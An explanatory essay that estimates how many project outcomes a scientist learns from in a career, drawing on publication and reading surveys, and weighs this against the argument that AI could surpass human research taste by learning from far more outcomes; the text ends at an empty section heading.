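# How many research outcomes a scientist learns from

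## Why the number of outcomes matters

Scientists learn which projects are worth doing partly by seeing how earlier projects turned out. Suppose a chemist has the money and time for one new project and three candidates: a safe extension of last year's paper, a new catalyst that a colleague thinks hopeless, and a measurement that nobody has yet managed to make. The chemist picks the catalyst and learns a year later whether it works and, if so, whether anyone cares. The chemist still knows nothing about how the other two projects would have turned out, unless someone else has tried them. Scientists make many such choices over a career and watch other people make many more. How many outcomes they see, and how much they learn from each, has become a practical question now that researchers train AI systems to make the same choices.

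Research taste is skill at judging, before the result is in, which problems, experiments and interpretations are worth pursuing. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks and mentors newcomers to that field, thinks people mostly learn it, though researchers often speak of it as a gift. His definition covers the choice of problem and every later decision without an obvious right answer, such as whether to spend a week on an odd result.

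Definitions of taste differ. *IdeaTaste* (2026), a benchmark for research proposals that AI agents write, defines it as the judgment of what to read, which problems to pursue and which methods to try. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, include the ability to propose good ideas as well as to judge them. A person can have one of these abilities without the other. Oliver Sourbut, who writes on the role of exploration in AI, compares them to the skills of a food critic, who can tell good recipes from bad ones, and a chef, who has to come up with them. Results train judgment more directly. When a project fails, the person who backed it learns that their judgment was wrong, but not what a better idea would have been.

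A research outcome is what someone learns about a research decision once its result is in, namely that the chosen project worked, failed or proved uninteresting. The catalyst is one of the chemist's own outcomes, because the chemist made or helped make that decision. If the chemist reads that a rival group succeeded at the difficult measurement, that is a second-hand outcome, one that comes from other people through reading, refereeing, advising or talking. Learning from second-hand outcomes is known as vicarious learning.

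### The data-volume argument

Nanda compares developing research taste to training a neural network, a program that starts out giving more or less random answers and improves as training adjusts its internal numbers, example by example. A newcomer's intuitions about research are also more or less random at first, and they too improve through many varied, high-quality examples. But, in Nanda's words, "you just don't get that much data". Feedback on the design of one experiment may arrive within hours or days, while feedback on a choice of project can take months or years, so researchers get the fewest examples for their largest decisions.

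If a shortage of examples holds people back, then a learner without the shortage ought to overtake them. That inference is the data-volume argument. It has four premises:

1. Research taste is largely prediction, and the predictor learns from examples of research decisions and their results.
2. A human scientist sees few such examples.
3. An AI system can have many more.
4. More examples, of the kind that is actually available, produce better prediction.

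The conclusion is that AI can surpass human research taste, because it can learn from far more outcomes than any career contains.

People who hold this view differ in how confidently they state it. Sourbut lists among AI's advantages in principle a "total observation quantity far outstripping the longest-lived human experts (to date)" and the ability of running copies to share what they observe, but he calls the ceiling unclear. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a bolder forecast in June 2024 in *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that automated AI researchers would read every machine-learning paper ever written, think deeply about every experiment their laboratory had run, learn from each of their copies, and so "rapidly accumulate the equivalent of millennia of experience". He thought systems as good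 as the best human AI researchers could easily arrive by the end of 2027.

Scientists develop research taste by learning from the outcomes of experiments. If a thousand copies of a scientist spend a year thinking about the same ten experiments, they accumulate a thousand years of thought but have only ten outcomes to learn from.

Estimating how many outcomes a scientist learns from directly tests the premise that people see few examples. The premise that AI has many more examples also depends on this number. If more examples do produce better prediction, the size of the expected improvement depends on how far the AI's supply exceeds the scientist's.

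### How well the premises hold

An anecdote from Aschenbrenner gives some support to the idea that taste is prediction. An intern at a leading AI company kept suggesting experiments, and a senior researcher kept replying that the result was already predictable and the run unnecessary. Aschenbrenner credits this to the senior researcher's years of trying things out on models. The story illustrates taste well but is poor evidence of its accuracy, because if nobody ran the experiments, nobody found out whether the senior researcher was right.

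One way to test predictions about research is to ask which of two ideas will work better before anyone tries either. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), the two ideas share a research goal and a set of benchmarks. For example, both might be methods of tricking a chatbot into breaking its safety rules, and the better one is whichever succeeds more often. The system combines an agent that searches for papers with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 further trained on 6,000 past pairs of ideas.

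*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) tested much smaller models on a similar task. An answer counted only if the model picked the better idea in both orders, so guessing would score about 25%. Without extra training, a Qwen model with eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) scored 25.3% and a Llama 3 model scored 30.0%. After training on pairs with known winners, small models could pick the better idea, even in a separate dataset built by a different method. So some part of taste behaves like a prediction that can be learned from examples.

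Scientific judgment also depends on personal preferences. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked seven researchers in quantum algorithms to compare 15 pairs of research proposals each. Their system scored all the proposals on six shared criteria, including novelty, generality and depth, and then learned how each person weighed them. When each proposal in a pair was stronger on a different criterion, researchers sometimes disagreed about which they preferred. Two scientists can agree about what will happen if a project goes ahead and still disagree about whether it is worth a year of work. More outcomes would improve their forecasts, but forecasts cannot settle whose preferences are better. The argument for more data also applies only weakly to inventing ideas. Across more than 90,000 AI-written proposals in *IdeaTaste*,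 the agents had more trouble developing concrete approaches that people pursue than finding the directions that human communities work on.

Whether an AI can have many more outcomes to learn from depends on the field. Aschenbrenner was writing about machine learning, where the whole experiment runs on a computer. Even there, he thought limited computing power was probably the most important bottleneck, because automated researchers would have no more of it for their experiments than human ones. He proposed running small experiments and extrapolating from them. He projected that within about four years one training cluster could run 100,000 experiments a year at the scale of GPT-4, or tens of millions at the scale of the older GPT-3. The chemist testing the catalyst has no small version of the experiment that takes so few resources to run.

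Sourbut distinguishes two ways for an AI to gain experience that is useful at the frontier of a field. It can absorb what people have already written, which is quick, but he expects this to stop short of the frontier because taste goes out of date as a field moves. Or it can learn by doing, through robots or human experimenters wearing headsets, which starts more slowly but has no such limit. Someone who thinks the volume of experience is what matters could accept all this and still reply that each person sees little of the frontier. If a field needs 1,000 experiments to advance by one step, an expert might see ten of them, while an AI whose copies do the work and pool the results would see all 1,000. The reply is sound if the AI can take part in the experiments, which depends as much on access to laboratories as on learning.

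The best evidence that more examples improve prediction comes from Tong and colleagues. From 2.1 million arXiv papers, they built 720,341 pairs from the same field and period in which one paper had significantly more citations than the other. A language model read both titles and abstracts, predicted which paper had more citations, and received a reward when it was right. Training raised the accuracy of a four-billion-parameter model from 58.1% to 77.3%, and that of a thirty-billion-parameter model from 69.7% to 82.7%, again counting only answers that stayed the same when the order of the two papers was swapped. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training examples, so each tenfold increase in data added about the same number of percentage points.

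On that curve, accuracy after *n* examples is *a* + *b* log₁₀ *n*, where *a* and *b* are constants for a given learner. A learner with *N* examples therefore leads an otherwise identical learner with *n* examples by *b* log₁₀(*N*/*n*), which depends only on the ratio of the two counts. A learner with 100 times as many examples leads by 2*b* percentage points, and one with 10,000 times as many leads by 4*b*. If an estimate of the human count is wrong by a factor of two, the predicted lead changes by only 0.3*b*, which helps because nobody is going to count a career's outcomes exactly. The formula cannot hold forever, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. It also comes from a language model, and people may not improve along the same curve.

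The evidence is also limited because the models learned to predict citations. Citations reflect how a community received a published paper, but the chemist wanted to know whether the catalyst would work. The pairs also could not include projects that were dropped and never written up. Tong and colleagues call citations an imperfect signal because some influential papers receive few citations at first.

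The field the examples came from mattered as well as their number. The smaller model gained 17.3 points on computer science and 8.8 on physics after training on computer-science pairs alone, but 22.4 on physics when its training included physics pairs. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking, a strong general model without this special training, scored 81.6%, almost level with the best of the trained models. Labelled outcomes can teach this sort of judgment, and very broad training seems to teach it too.

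### Throughput, efficiency and choice

Even an exact count of outcomes would measure only one of the factors that determine how fast a learner improves. Sourbut distinguishes three. Throughput is the quantity of experience, or how many experiments someone runs and how quickly the data come in. Modelling efficiency is how much general understanding the learner draws from each observation. Exploration quality is how well the learner chooses informative things to try next, which relies on taste, helped by deliberate planning.

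The chemist could raise throughput by testing twice as many catalysts. Working out why one catalyst failed, and so ruling out a whole family of them, improves modelling efficiency and takes no extra experiments. Better exploration quality means choosing the next catalyst well, which benefits every experiment that follows. *TastyBench*, another attempt to measure taste in language models, is based on the same idea, that a model with strong taste gains more insight from less computing power because it picks the right experiment. Better choices also produce more informative outcomes, which improve taste further.

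The number of outcomes a scientist has seen measures throughput. Scientists differ in how much they learn from each outcome, so two who have seen the same twenty can have learned very different amounts. Nanda advises researchers to write down a prediction before the result arrives and to ask afterwards whether luck, execution or judgment decided it, because each outcome shows much more than whether the work succeeded.

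The gap in efficiency may be much wider between people and machines. Sourbut says the basic training method for neural networks seems to need far more examples than people do, though he suspects the difference may be shrinking as models grow. If a scientist learns as much from one outcome as an AI learns from *k*, the AI must see *k* times as many outcomes to learn as much as the scientist. If *k* is 100, an AI that has seen fifty careers' worth of outcomes has still learned less from them than a scientist learns in one career.

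However, *k* is not fixed. In *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion*, the research organisation Forethought points out that progress in AI software means getting the same capabilities from less computation and less data. Forecasts of very fast software progress therefore depend on better examples, but not on an ever-growing supply of them. Sourbut also leaves room for *k* to change, since one of his three ways to choose better experiments is superhuman efficiency in learning from observations. Another is a large increase in observations. The third is reasoning at great length on top of weak taste, from which he expects sharply diminishing returns.

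## What counts as one research outcome

A chemist who tests a catalyst at forty temperatures and then gives up on it has seen forty outcomes about the effect of temperature, but only one, a failure, about whether to work on that catalyst. Comparing a scientist's experience with an AI system's training data therefore requires choosing what counts as one outcome, and that choice can change the count by a factor of thousands.

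A run is one execution of a procedure. An experiment is a set of runs that together answer one question. A project is the work on a larger question, from when a researcher takes it up until they finish or drop it. A paper is a published account of part of a project, a whole project, or several projects. A research programme is a series of projects that depend on the same uncertain assumption.

| Unit | Example | Decision on which the result gives feedback |
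|---|---|---|
| Run | One reaction at 80 °C | Which settings to try, and whether the procedure works at all |
| Experiment | The same reaction at forty temperatures | Whether this was a good way to test the question |
| Project | A year spent finding out whether the catalyst is any use | Whether to take up this problem with this approach |
| Paper | An article on the catalyst | What to write up and how to present it |
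| Programme | Ten years on one family of catalysts | Which area to build a laboratory around |

A result at one level is weak evidence about decisions at another. For example, a student can run forty clean reactions for a project that wasn't worth starting, and months of broken equipment don't necessarily mean the project was a bad choice.

### One model, 4,789 training jobs

In machine learning, different ways of counting outcomes can give very different totals. Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, examined the records of one project to find out how much computing it takes to develop a language-processing model. Over 172 days, the project's team ran 4,789 training jobs, which produced one model and one prize-winning paper.

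Each job was a run, which trained the network once with one choice of settings. The jobs came from 123 small grid searches, in which researchers list a few values for each setting and try every combination. An average search had about 39 jobs, and the team ran about 28 jobs a day. The shortest jobs lasted three minutes because the program crashed, so the team could learn only that the code had a fault. Strubell and colleagues put one round of tuning at 24 jobs. The whole project took about 200 times as many, so most of the computing went to development rather than to a final round of tuning.

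The team therefore had thousands of outcomes about settings and code, at most 123 about which comparisons were worth running, and one about whether the project was worth doing.

Biologists face the same question when they count the animals in an experiment. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (2010) defines the experimental unit as the smallest entity that researchers can randomly assign to a treatment. If someone takes blood from one rat in the morning and again in the afternoon, the sample size is still one, because it is the number of rats. Similarly, the right unit for counting research outcomes is whatever the scientist was deciding about. The 4,789 jobs are repeated measurements of one project if the question is how well the team chooses projects, but they count for much more if the question is how well it chooses settings.

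### The same count in other fields

Chemistry can also produce runs quickly. Air Street Press' *AI needs science's search history* describes a mobile robot at Liverpool that ran 688 experiments in eight days. The robot mixed ingredients for a photocatalyst, a substance that uses light to drive a reaction, and could change ten variables in the mixture. A search program chose each new batch based on earlier results, and the best mixtures were six times as active as the initial ones. But people had already chosen the goal and the range of mixtures to search, so the 688 experiments gave one outcome about whether the search was worth starting. A synthetic chemist doing the same search by hand would also get one such outcome, but would take far longer.

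A mathematician may have almost no experiments to run, apart from checking small cases. When an attempted proof fails, the mathematician learns that one approach does not work, but often cannot tell whether the conjecture is false or just hard to prove. A project can therefore end without a clear outcome, and the mathematician may never know whether to count it as a mistake.

In particle physics the runs are collisions, and an accelerator produces millions of them every second, but results from the largest decisions come very rarely. Theorists proposed the Higgs boson, the particle associated with the mechanism that gives other particles mass, in 1964. Experimenters at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, announced its discovery 48 years later, in 2012, a gap longer than most careers. Thousands of physicists worked on that search, but few had any part in deciding to build the machine,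 so most saw the outcome of a decision that others had made.

A medicinal chemist designs molecules that might become drugs and can measure how strongly each one acts on its target. Turning a promising compound into an approved drug takes many years and usually fails, so a medicinal chemist may retire without seeing one approved. Counting approvals would give that chemist a lifetime total of zero, even after decades of finding out which compounds were poisonous, which broke down in the body and which were good enough to test in patients. An approval is therefore too large a unit. A sensible project to count is the attempt to find one compound worth testing in patients, because the chemist can see its result within a career.

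### The experiments nobody ran

The team that ran 4,789 jobs learned nothing directly about the projects it turned down. A record that shows results only for the options someone chose to try has selective labels. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) uses bail decisions to explain the problem. The court finds out whether a defendant would come back for the hearing only if the judge releases that defendant. The released defendants are not a random sample, because the judge chose them, so their behaviour does not show how well a different way of choosing would have worked.

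When a laboratory plans its work, it often judges more experiments than it can run. Suppose its members have five experiments in mind and time for one. They judge the chances of each, agree on one and run it, and a month later it works. They have feedback on only one of their five judgments, so they know that the experiment they chose was a reasonable bet but not whether it was the best of the five.

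After twenty such meetings the laboratory has judged 100 experiments, run 20 and rejected 80. Suppose 12 of the 20 worked, a success rate of 60%. The laboratory's records don't show how many of the rejected experiments would have worked. If 60% would have, the members could have done as well by choosing at random, but if only 10% would have, their taste is excellent.

The gap also means that a laboratory finds out when it has backed a bad experiment, but usually not when it has rejected a good one, unless someone else tries it.

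An AI system that learns from such records has the same gap. Air Street Press points out that a model can learn from them to imitate a laboratory's taste, but that the records cannot show whether the taste was good. Its example is a laboratory that never used cryo-electron microscopy, a way of imaging frozen molecules, because it did not own the microscope. A model trained on that laboratory's choices would learn that the method is rarely the right one.

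Selective labels are much less of a problem for runs than for projects. A grid search tries every combination on its list, so even the bad settings have results. A project takes months, and few laboratories could try every one they thought of.

One partial remedy, used by Lakkaraju and colleagues, is to compare decision-makers. Lenient judges release some defendants of the sort that strict judges jail, so the lenient judges' records include outcomes for those defendants. Similarly, in research, one laboratory may take up an idea that another rejected. This comparison is less clean than the one between judges who draw on the same pool of cases, because the laboratory that took up the idea may have had better equipment for it. Another partial remedy, suggested by Air Street Press, is for a laboratory to sometimes run its second choice as well, when both options are plausible and the stakes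 justify the cost. A funder could set aside a small part of a grant for this.

People who test AI still face this problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the central difficulty as judging a new system on data that came from the decisions it is meant to improve.

### Learning from a sample of one

A scientist who gets one labelled outcome from a year of work may still learn many things from it. March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991), in *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, asked how organisations learn from very few events. They examined two strategies. An organisation can experience an event more richly, by attending to more of its details and interpreting them in more than one way. It can also simulate experience, by studying events that nearly happened and imagining histories that did not happen. The title's "or fewer" refers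 to this second strategy.

Both approaches are useful to airlines, which have fewer accidents to learn from as flying becomes safer. Flight Safety Foundation's *The Need for Learning From All Operations* (2022) draws on March to recommend treating an accident as a detailed story instead of a single data point. The story contains many smaller events, which people with different expertise will interpret differently. The report also recommends treating what happened as one of a range of possible outcomes, since the outcome doesn't always reflect how good the practice was.

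The chemist can do the same with a failed catalyst. Perhaps the molecule was easy to make and bound the right ingredient, but fell apart after nine hours in a process that needed ten. The chemist learns more from these details of a near-miss than from knowing only that the catalyst failed. The chemist can also ask what would have happened with a more stable version, or with the difficult measurement instead of the catalyst.

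Imagined histories do not solve the problem of selective labels, because the chemist imagines results for the four experiments nobody ran using the same judgment that rejected those experiments. If the chemist was wrong to think one of them hopeless, the chemist will probably imagine it failing. The exercise may still usefully expose an assumption that nobody had noticed.

Near-misses involve real events, but people can draw opposite lessons from them. NASA drew the wrong one before it lost the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. *Dealing with Unusual Experiences* (Garud, Dunbar and Bartel, 2010) describes how pieces of foam had fallen on most earlier shuttle flights without causing significant damage. NASA had once considered this a safety risk but came to accept it, counting dozens of harmless strikes as successes when it could have counted them as warnings. When a larger-looking piece fell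 during *Columbia*'s last flight, some engineers wanted immediate tests, but others argued from past experience that there was no need. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth.

March and colleagues caution that the methods they studied do not guarantee valid knowledge or better performance. *Experiencing the Improbable*, a later paper on the subject, describes how a rare event can be viewed either as evidence of how often such events happen or as something unique to make sense of. However much sense a chemist makes of a single project, it adds one observation to an estimate of how often the chemist's risky projects succeed.

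### Lessons that share the same luck

Suppose the catalyst the colleague thought hopeless works. The chemist draws five lessons: the colleague is too pessimistic, related metals are worth trying, quick screening tests are reliable, cheap starting materials are good enough, and the new student is talented. All five lessons lose their support at once when someone discovers a year later that the reaction ran only because one bottle contained a trace of palladium, a metal that catalyses many reactions by itself.

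Five lessons from five separate projects would be much safer than five that all depend on the same bottle. If each lesson had a 20% chance of being wrong and the errors were independent, all five would be wrong about once in 3,000 cases. If they all depended on the same bottle, all five would be wrong in one case out of five.

Scientists often miss this kind of dependence in their own data. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?*, surveyed animal studies in which researchers treated the parents and looked for effects in the offspring. Because the treatment is given to the mother, ten of her pups are closer to one observation of its effect than to ten. Only 22% of the studies had replicated the correct unit. Another 46% had counted dependent observations as independent, and the remaining 32% gave too little information to tell.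 Lessons from one project are also dependent, so any total of them needs a correction for what they share.

Some of the chemist's lessons hold whether or not the bottle was contaminated. If the chemist also noticed that an instrument drifts overnight, that remains true because it rests on many separate readings. Close observation can also make the main outcome more trustworthy. A chemist who had written down why the catalyst should work, and which short-lived compound should form along the way, could have looked for that compound and become suspicious when it was missing. So March and colleagues are right that people can learn a great deal from one event.

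From here on, an outcome means the outcome of a project unless another unit is given, because choosing projects is the part of research taste with the fewest results to learn from. Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, writes in *Research Taste Exercises* that a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback on taste each year. Papers are easier to count over a career, but counting them leaves out unpublished projects. A career contains fewer programmes than projects, but scientists learn how a programme is going largely from its projects.

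## Projects and papers in one career

Databases list most of the papers that scientists publish, but nobody keeps a list of the projects they start and abandon. The easiest way to estimate how many outcomes scientists see from their own projects during a career is to count their papers, then correct for the differences between papers and projects.

### How many papers a scientist publishes

In *Publishing Habits*, Grimwade surveyed 323 readers of the magazine *The Scientist*. They had published a median of 27 peer-reviewed papers in careers with a median length of 12.5 years, or about 2.2 papers a year. More than one in ten had published at least 100. Nearly three quarters had published in the previous twelve months, so most were active researchers. People with few papers may have been less inclined to answer.

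*Productivity of a Scientist*, the first chapter of the book *The Science of Science*, draws on an analysis of 53 million authors and nearly 90 million papers. Scientists averaged about two papers a year throughout the twentieth century and about 2.5 in 2015. At those rates, someone who publishes for thirty years would have 60 to 75 papers.

*Estimates of the Continuously Publishing Core in the Scientific Workforce* (Ioannidis, Boyack and Klavans, 2014) covers about 15 million authors who published between 1996 and 2011. About 1% of them (150,608) published every year. These authors had a median of 94 papers each, compared with one for everyone else, and 42% of all the papers had at least one of them as an author. The number of outcomes a scientist learns from therefore depends heavily on who counts as a scientist. For a comparison with AI, the relevant people are those who made a career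 of research.

In *Quantifying Lifetime Productivity Changes*, Kwiek and Szymula followed about 325,000 scientists in 38 mostly rich countries who had been publishing for at least 25 years and were still active in 2022. Their median career had lasted 31 years. The table gives the median yearly output in six fields for those who had been publishing for 25 to 35 years. These figures give less weight to papers in less-cited journals, so the actual numbers of papers are higher.

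| Field | Publishing years 5–14 | Publishing years 15–24 | 2018–2022 | Rough total, years 5–31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 0.49 | 0.86 | 1.40 | 23 |
| Mathematics | 0.76 | 0.98 | 1.18 | 26 |
| Medicine | 0.88 | 1.43 | 1.93 | 37 |
| Biology | 1.01 | 1.53 | 1.77 | 38 |
| Chemistry | 1.39 | 2.20 | 2.26 | 52 |
| Physics | 1.51 | 2.09 | 2.30 | 52 |

The last column adds ten years at the early rate, ten at the middle rate and seven at the most recent rate. It is only a rough guide, because it leaves out the first four years and because the sum of medians is not the median of the sums. The figure for computer science may be low partly because the weights come from journal rankings, while computer scientists publish mainly at conferences.

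Output also varies widely among scientists in the same field. In a later version of the study, Kwiek and Szymula sorted late-career scientists into tenths by output. In medicine, the score needed to enter the top tenth was 16 times the highest score in the bottom tenth and about four times the median. In mathematics, it was 12 times the highest score in the bottom tenth and three times the median. These differences often persist, as 52% of the scientists in the top tenth in mid-career had already been there early in their careers.

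Samuel Way and colleagues found a similar spread among 2,453 computer science professors in the United States and Canada. According to Newswise, the professors had more than 200,000 publications, an average of over 80 each, and about 20% of the professors wrote half of them. That is roughly 200 papers for each professor in the most productive fifth and 50 for each of the others.

### Lotka's law

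In 1926 Alfred Lotka counted the papers of 6,891 authors in an index of chemistry publications. He found that the number of authors with *N* papers falls roughly as 1/*N*². For every 100 authors with one paper, about 25 have two (100/2²), 11 have three (100/3²), and one has ten (100/10²).

Under Lotka's law, about 61% of authors have exactly one paper, so the median is one. The mean depends on how many papers the most prolific author has. It is 3.2 if that author has 100 papers and 4.6 if they have 1,000. In Ioannidis and colleagues' data, authors who did not publish every year had a median of one paper and a mean of 4.9.

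The same thing happens among people with full careers. Suppose 100 mathematicians have 60 papers each, and Paul Erdős, who wrote 1,475, joins them. The mean rises from 60 to 74, while the median stays at 60. The late-career physicists in Kwiek and Szymula's study similarly had a mean output of 5.5 a year but a median of 2.3. The median is therefore the better guide to how much a typical scientist has had a chance to learn.

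William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, tried to explain why some scientists publish far more papers than others. He proposed that a scientist must clear eight hurdles to publish a paper, and that their output is proportional to the product of the chances of clearing each one. Someone twice as likely as a colleague to clear three of the hurdles, and equally likely to clear the rest, would then publish eight times as many papers.

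Some of Shockley's hurdles, such as finding a good problem, recognising a worthwhile result and knowing when to stop, test research taste. Writing adequately and being determined to submit the paper are hurdles that have little to do with taste. Two scientists can therefore work on the same number of projects and publish very different numbers of papers. If so, differences in paper counts probably exaggerate differences in how many outcomes scientists have seen.

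### From papers to projects

Three corrections turn a count of papers into an estimate of own outcomes:

own outcomes ≈ (*P* × *s* ÷ *m*) × (1 + *r*)

Here *P* is the number of papers in a career, *s* is the share of them whose projects the scientist had a real part in choosing, *m* is the number of papers per published project, and *r* is the number of unpublished projects per published one.

**Papers without a real decision.** Many authors had no say in whether the project went ahead. *Productivity of a Scientist* gives the example of laboratory technicians who are named on a hundred papers or more but rarely get credit as the intellectual owners of the research. In the data from Ioannidis and colleagues, 25.8 million papers had about 92 million authorships, or about 3.6 authors each, which allows a rough estimate of *s*. If one author of each paper chose the project, 28% of authorships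 came with a real decision, and if two authors shared the choice, 56% did. A professor who only approved a student's idea learned the outcome mainly from the student, so it counts as second-hand.

**Several papers from one project.** Researchers sometimes split a study into the smallest pieces a journal will accept, a practice known as salami publishing, or write several papers from the same data. Way and colleagues found that computer science professors averaged about one paper a year in 1970 and four in recent years, and thought the likely reasons were more collaboration and more incremental papers. Neither gives a scientist more projects to learn from. But some papers report several small projects at once, which brings *m* closer to one.

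A scientist also learns from projects that never become papers, so counting papers misses some of the outcomes the scientist has seen. The cleanest way to measure how many it misses is to take a register where researchers record studies before they know the results, wait several years, and check which studies were published.

Even a perfect check of this kind would not give *r* directly. A register misses failed projects that people dropped before they had a plan to register. It also lists studies rather than projects. If two of a project's five studies are published, the project has a paper even though the other three studies do not. The values of *r* below are therefore assumptions, and the middle case for a typical scientist is one unpublished project for each published one.

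| | Typical: low | Typical: middle | Typical: high | Prolific: low | Prolific: middle | Prolific: high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers in a career (*P*) | 40 | 60 | 75 | 150 | 200 | 280 |
| Share with a real decision (*s*) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Papers per published project (*m*) | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Unpublished projects per published one (*r*) | 0.25 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
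| **Own project outcomes** | **8** | **40** | **150** | **18** | **80** | **336** |

In the middle case, a typical scientist publishes 60 papers in thirty years and has a real part in choosing the work behind 30 of them. Those 30 papers come from 20 projects, and another 20 projects are never published, for a total of 40 outcomes.

The low figure of 40 papers is within the range of the field totals above, and 75 is thirty years of papers at the 2015 rate. For the prolific scientist, 150 papers is five a year for thirty years, and 200 is about the average for the most productive fifth of the computer science professors. The high figure comes from *Statistical regularities in the rank-citation profile of scientists* (Petersen, Stanley and Succi, 2011), which studied 100 leading physicists with an average of 278 papers each.

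The prolific scientist has a lower *s* in every column, because someone with 200 papers has probably taken less part in choosing each project. Their *r* is also lower, because being prolific partly means finishing and submitting work that others would leave unpublished. Under these assumptions, the prolific scientist has 3.3 times as many papers as the typical scientist but only twice as many outcomes. With the typical scientist's values of *s* and *r*, the prolific scientist would have about 133 outcomes instead of 80.

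The low and high columns are extremes because every assumption in them errs in the same direction. If the four errors are independent, some will cancel out, and combining them on a logarithmic scale gives a range of about 17 to 80 outcomes for the typical scientist and 35 to 165 for the prolific one. To reach 336 outcomes, the prolific scientist would have to take a real part in choosing nearly one new project a month for thirty years, so that figure is best read as an upper limit.

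For the typical scientist, the total depends most on *s*, the share of papers that involved a real decision. Changing *s* from its low to its high value multiplies the total by 2.7, while changing any one of the other three inputs roughly doubles it. Better data on who chose each project would therefore improve the estimate more than a better count of papers.

Another check, which doesn't use papers, comes from Chris Olah's remark that a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback on taste each year. If "a few" means two or three, that is about 60 to 90 over thirty years. This is above the middle estimate for a typical scientist, but near the top of the narrower range.

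This uncertainty matters little to the data-volume argument if accuracy grows with the logarithm of the number of examples. The full range, from 8 to 150 outcomes, would change an AI's predicted lead by only about 1.3*b*, where *b* is the gain in accuracy from a tenfold increase in data.

### Early in a career

Scientists collect these outcomes at an uneven rate. In Kwiek and Szymula's medical data, a scientist in publishing year 14, nearly halfway through the career, had produced only about a quarter of the papers for years 5 to 31. Some of the later increase is probably due to larger teams, which add papers without adding decisions. Careers also vary widely. Way and colleagues found that only about a fifth of the computer scientists they studied followed the textbook pattern of a quick rise and a slow decline in publishing.

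If the typical scientist's 40 outcomes arrive in the same proportion, the scientist has seen about ten of them by publishing year 14. Grimwade's readers seem to have been faster, since their 27 papers in 12.5 years convert to 18 outcomes under the middle assumptions.

A doctoral student has time for far fewer projects, about two to five if the doctorate takes four or five years and each project takes one or two. When the supervisor chooses the project, as often happens with the first one, the student learns a lot about how to carry out a project but little about how to pick one.

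A student can learn little about their own taste from so few outcomes. Suppose each project one student picks has a 60% chance of succeeding, and each project another student picks has a 30% chance. After four projects, the second student has about a one in three chance of seeing at least half of them succeed and concluding that their taste is good. After forty projects, that chance is below 1%.

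Kwiek and Szymula report that about a third of scientists stop publishing within five years of starting and about half within ten. Someone who leaves at that point has completed perhaps ten of their own projects, even if they go on to use their research judgment in a company laboratory or a funding agency.

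## Papers read and refereed

A typical scientist sees the outcomes of about 40 of their own projects in thirty years and reads about 40 papers every three months. Reading is by far the largest source of research outcomes by count, but most of the papers scientists read teach them little about how to choose a project.

### How many articles scientists read

In 1977 Donald King began surveying American scientists about their reading, and Carol Tenopir, an information scientist at the University of Tennessee, later ran the surveys with him. The main question has always been how many scholarly articles the person has read in the past 30 days. A reading counts only if the person went beyond the title and abstract into the body. Tenopir and King multiply the answer by 12 to get a yearly figure. They also ask about the last article each person read, because people remember one recent reading better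 than a month of them.

*Electronic journals and changes in scholarly article seeking and reading patterns* (Tenopir, King and colleagues, 2009) tracks survey answers up to 2005. Over that time, the number of readings per person rose from about 150 a year to 280, but the average reading shrank from 48 minutes to 31, so total reading time rose only from about 120 hours a year to 144. Medical faculty reported 414 readings a year at about 25 minutes each, and social scientists reported 233. Engineers spent 43 minutes on each reading.

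*Scholarly article seeking, reading, and use* (Tenopir, King and colleagues, 2015) reports a 2012 survey of five American universities. Respondents read a mean of 20.7 articles a month, with a median of 15. Without the humanities, which earlier surveys had left out, the mean was about 22 a month, or 264 a year. The average reading took about 31 minutes, as in 2005.

*Scientific American*'s *Scientists Reading Fewer Papers for First Time in 35 Years* reprints a *Nature* story that described a drop from 27 articles a month to 22. Phil Davis, a publishing consultant who writes for the blog The Scholarly Kitchen, doubted that reading had fallen at all. In 2005 some people had reported reading nothing that month and others as many as 255 articles, and a few extreme answers can shift the mean a lot. The two surveys also had only one university in common, and the response rate had fallen from 28%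 to 8%.

Tenopir reanalysed the data using medians and confidence intervals after Davis raised this with her, and found no statistical difference between 2005 and 2012. *Nature* corrected the story and changed the headline to suggest that reading might have peaked. Davis thought this also went too far, because two similar results cannot show that a decades-long rise has ended.

Later surveys found similar means. *Changes in Scholarly Reading in Finland Over a Decade* (Tenopir, Late and colleagues) reported a mean of about 20 articles read a month in 2016. *Seeking, Reading, and Use of Scholarly Articles* (Tenopir, Christian and Kaufman, 2019) reported a mean of 19.9 in an international survey in 2018, but a median of only 10. Most respondents came through an engineering society and a social science publisher, so they do not represent scientists in general. Still, the typical scientist probably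 reads 10 to 15 articles a month, and a minority of heavy readers raises the mean to 20.

These numbers rely on memory, which King, Tenopir and Clarke (2006) tried to check in *Measuring Total Reading of Journal Articles*. They asked 685 paediatricians how many articles they read in a typical month from the journal *Pediatrics*, and the average answer was 2.9. They also showed the paediatricians a list of articles from one issue and asked how much of each they had read. Those answers implied 5.9 readings a month. But about half of these covered only part of the text, and counting only people who had read most of an article brought the figure back to 2.9. The respondents may have left partly read articles out of their monthly estimates. Counting partial readings can therefore double the total.

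### What AI summaries change

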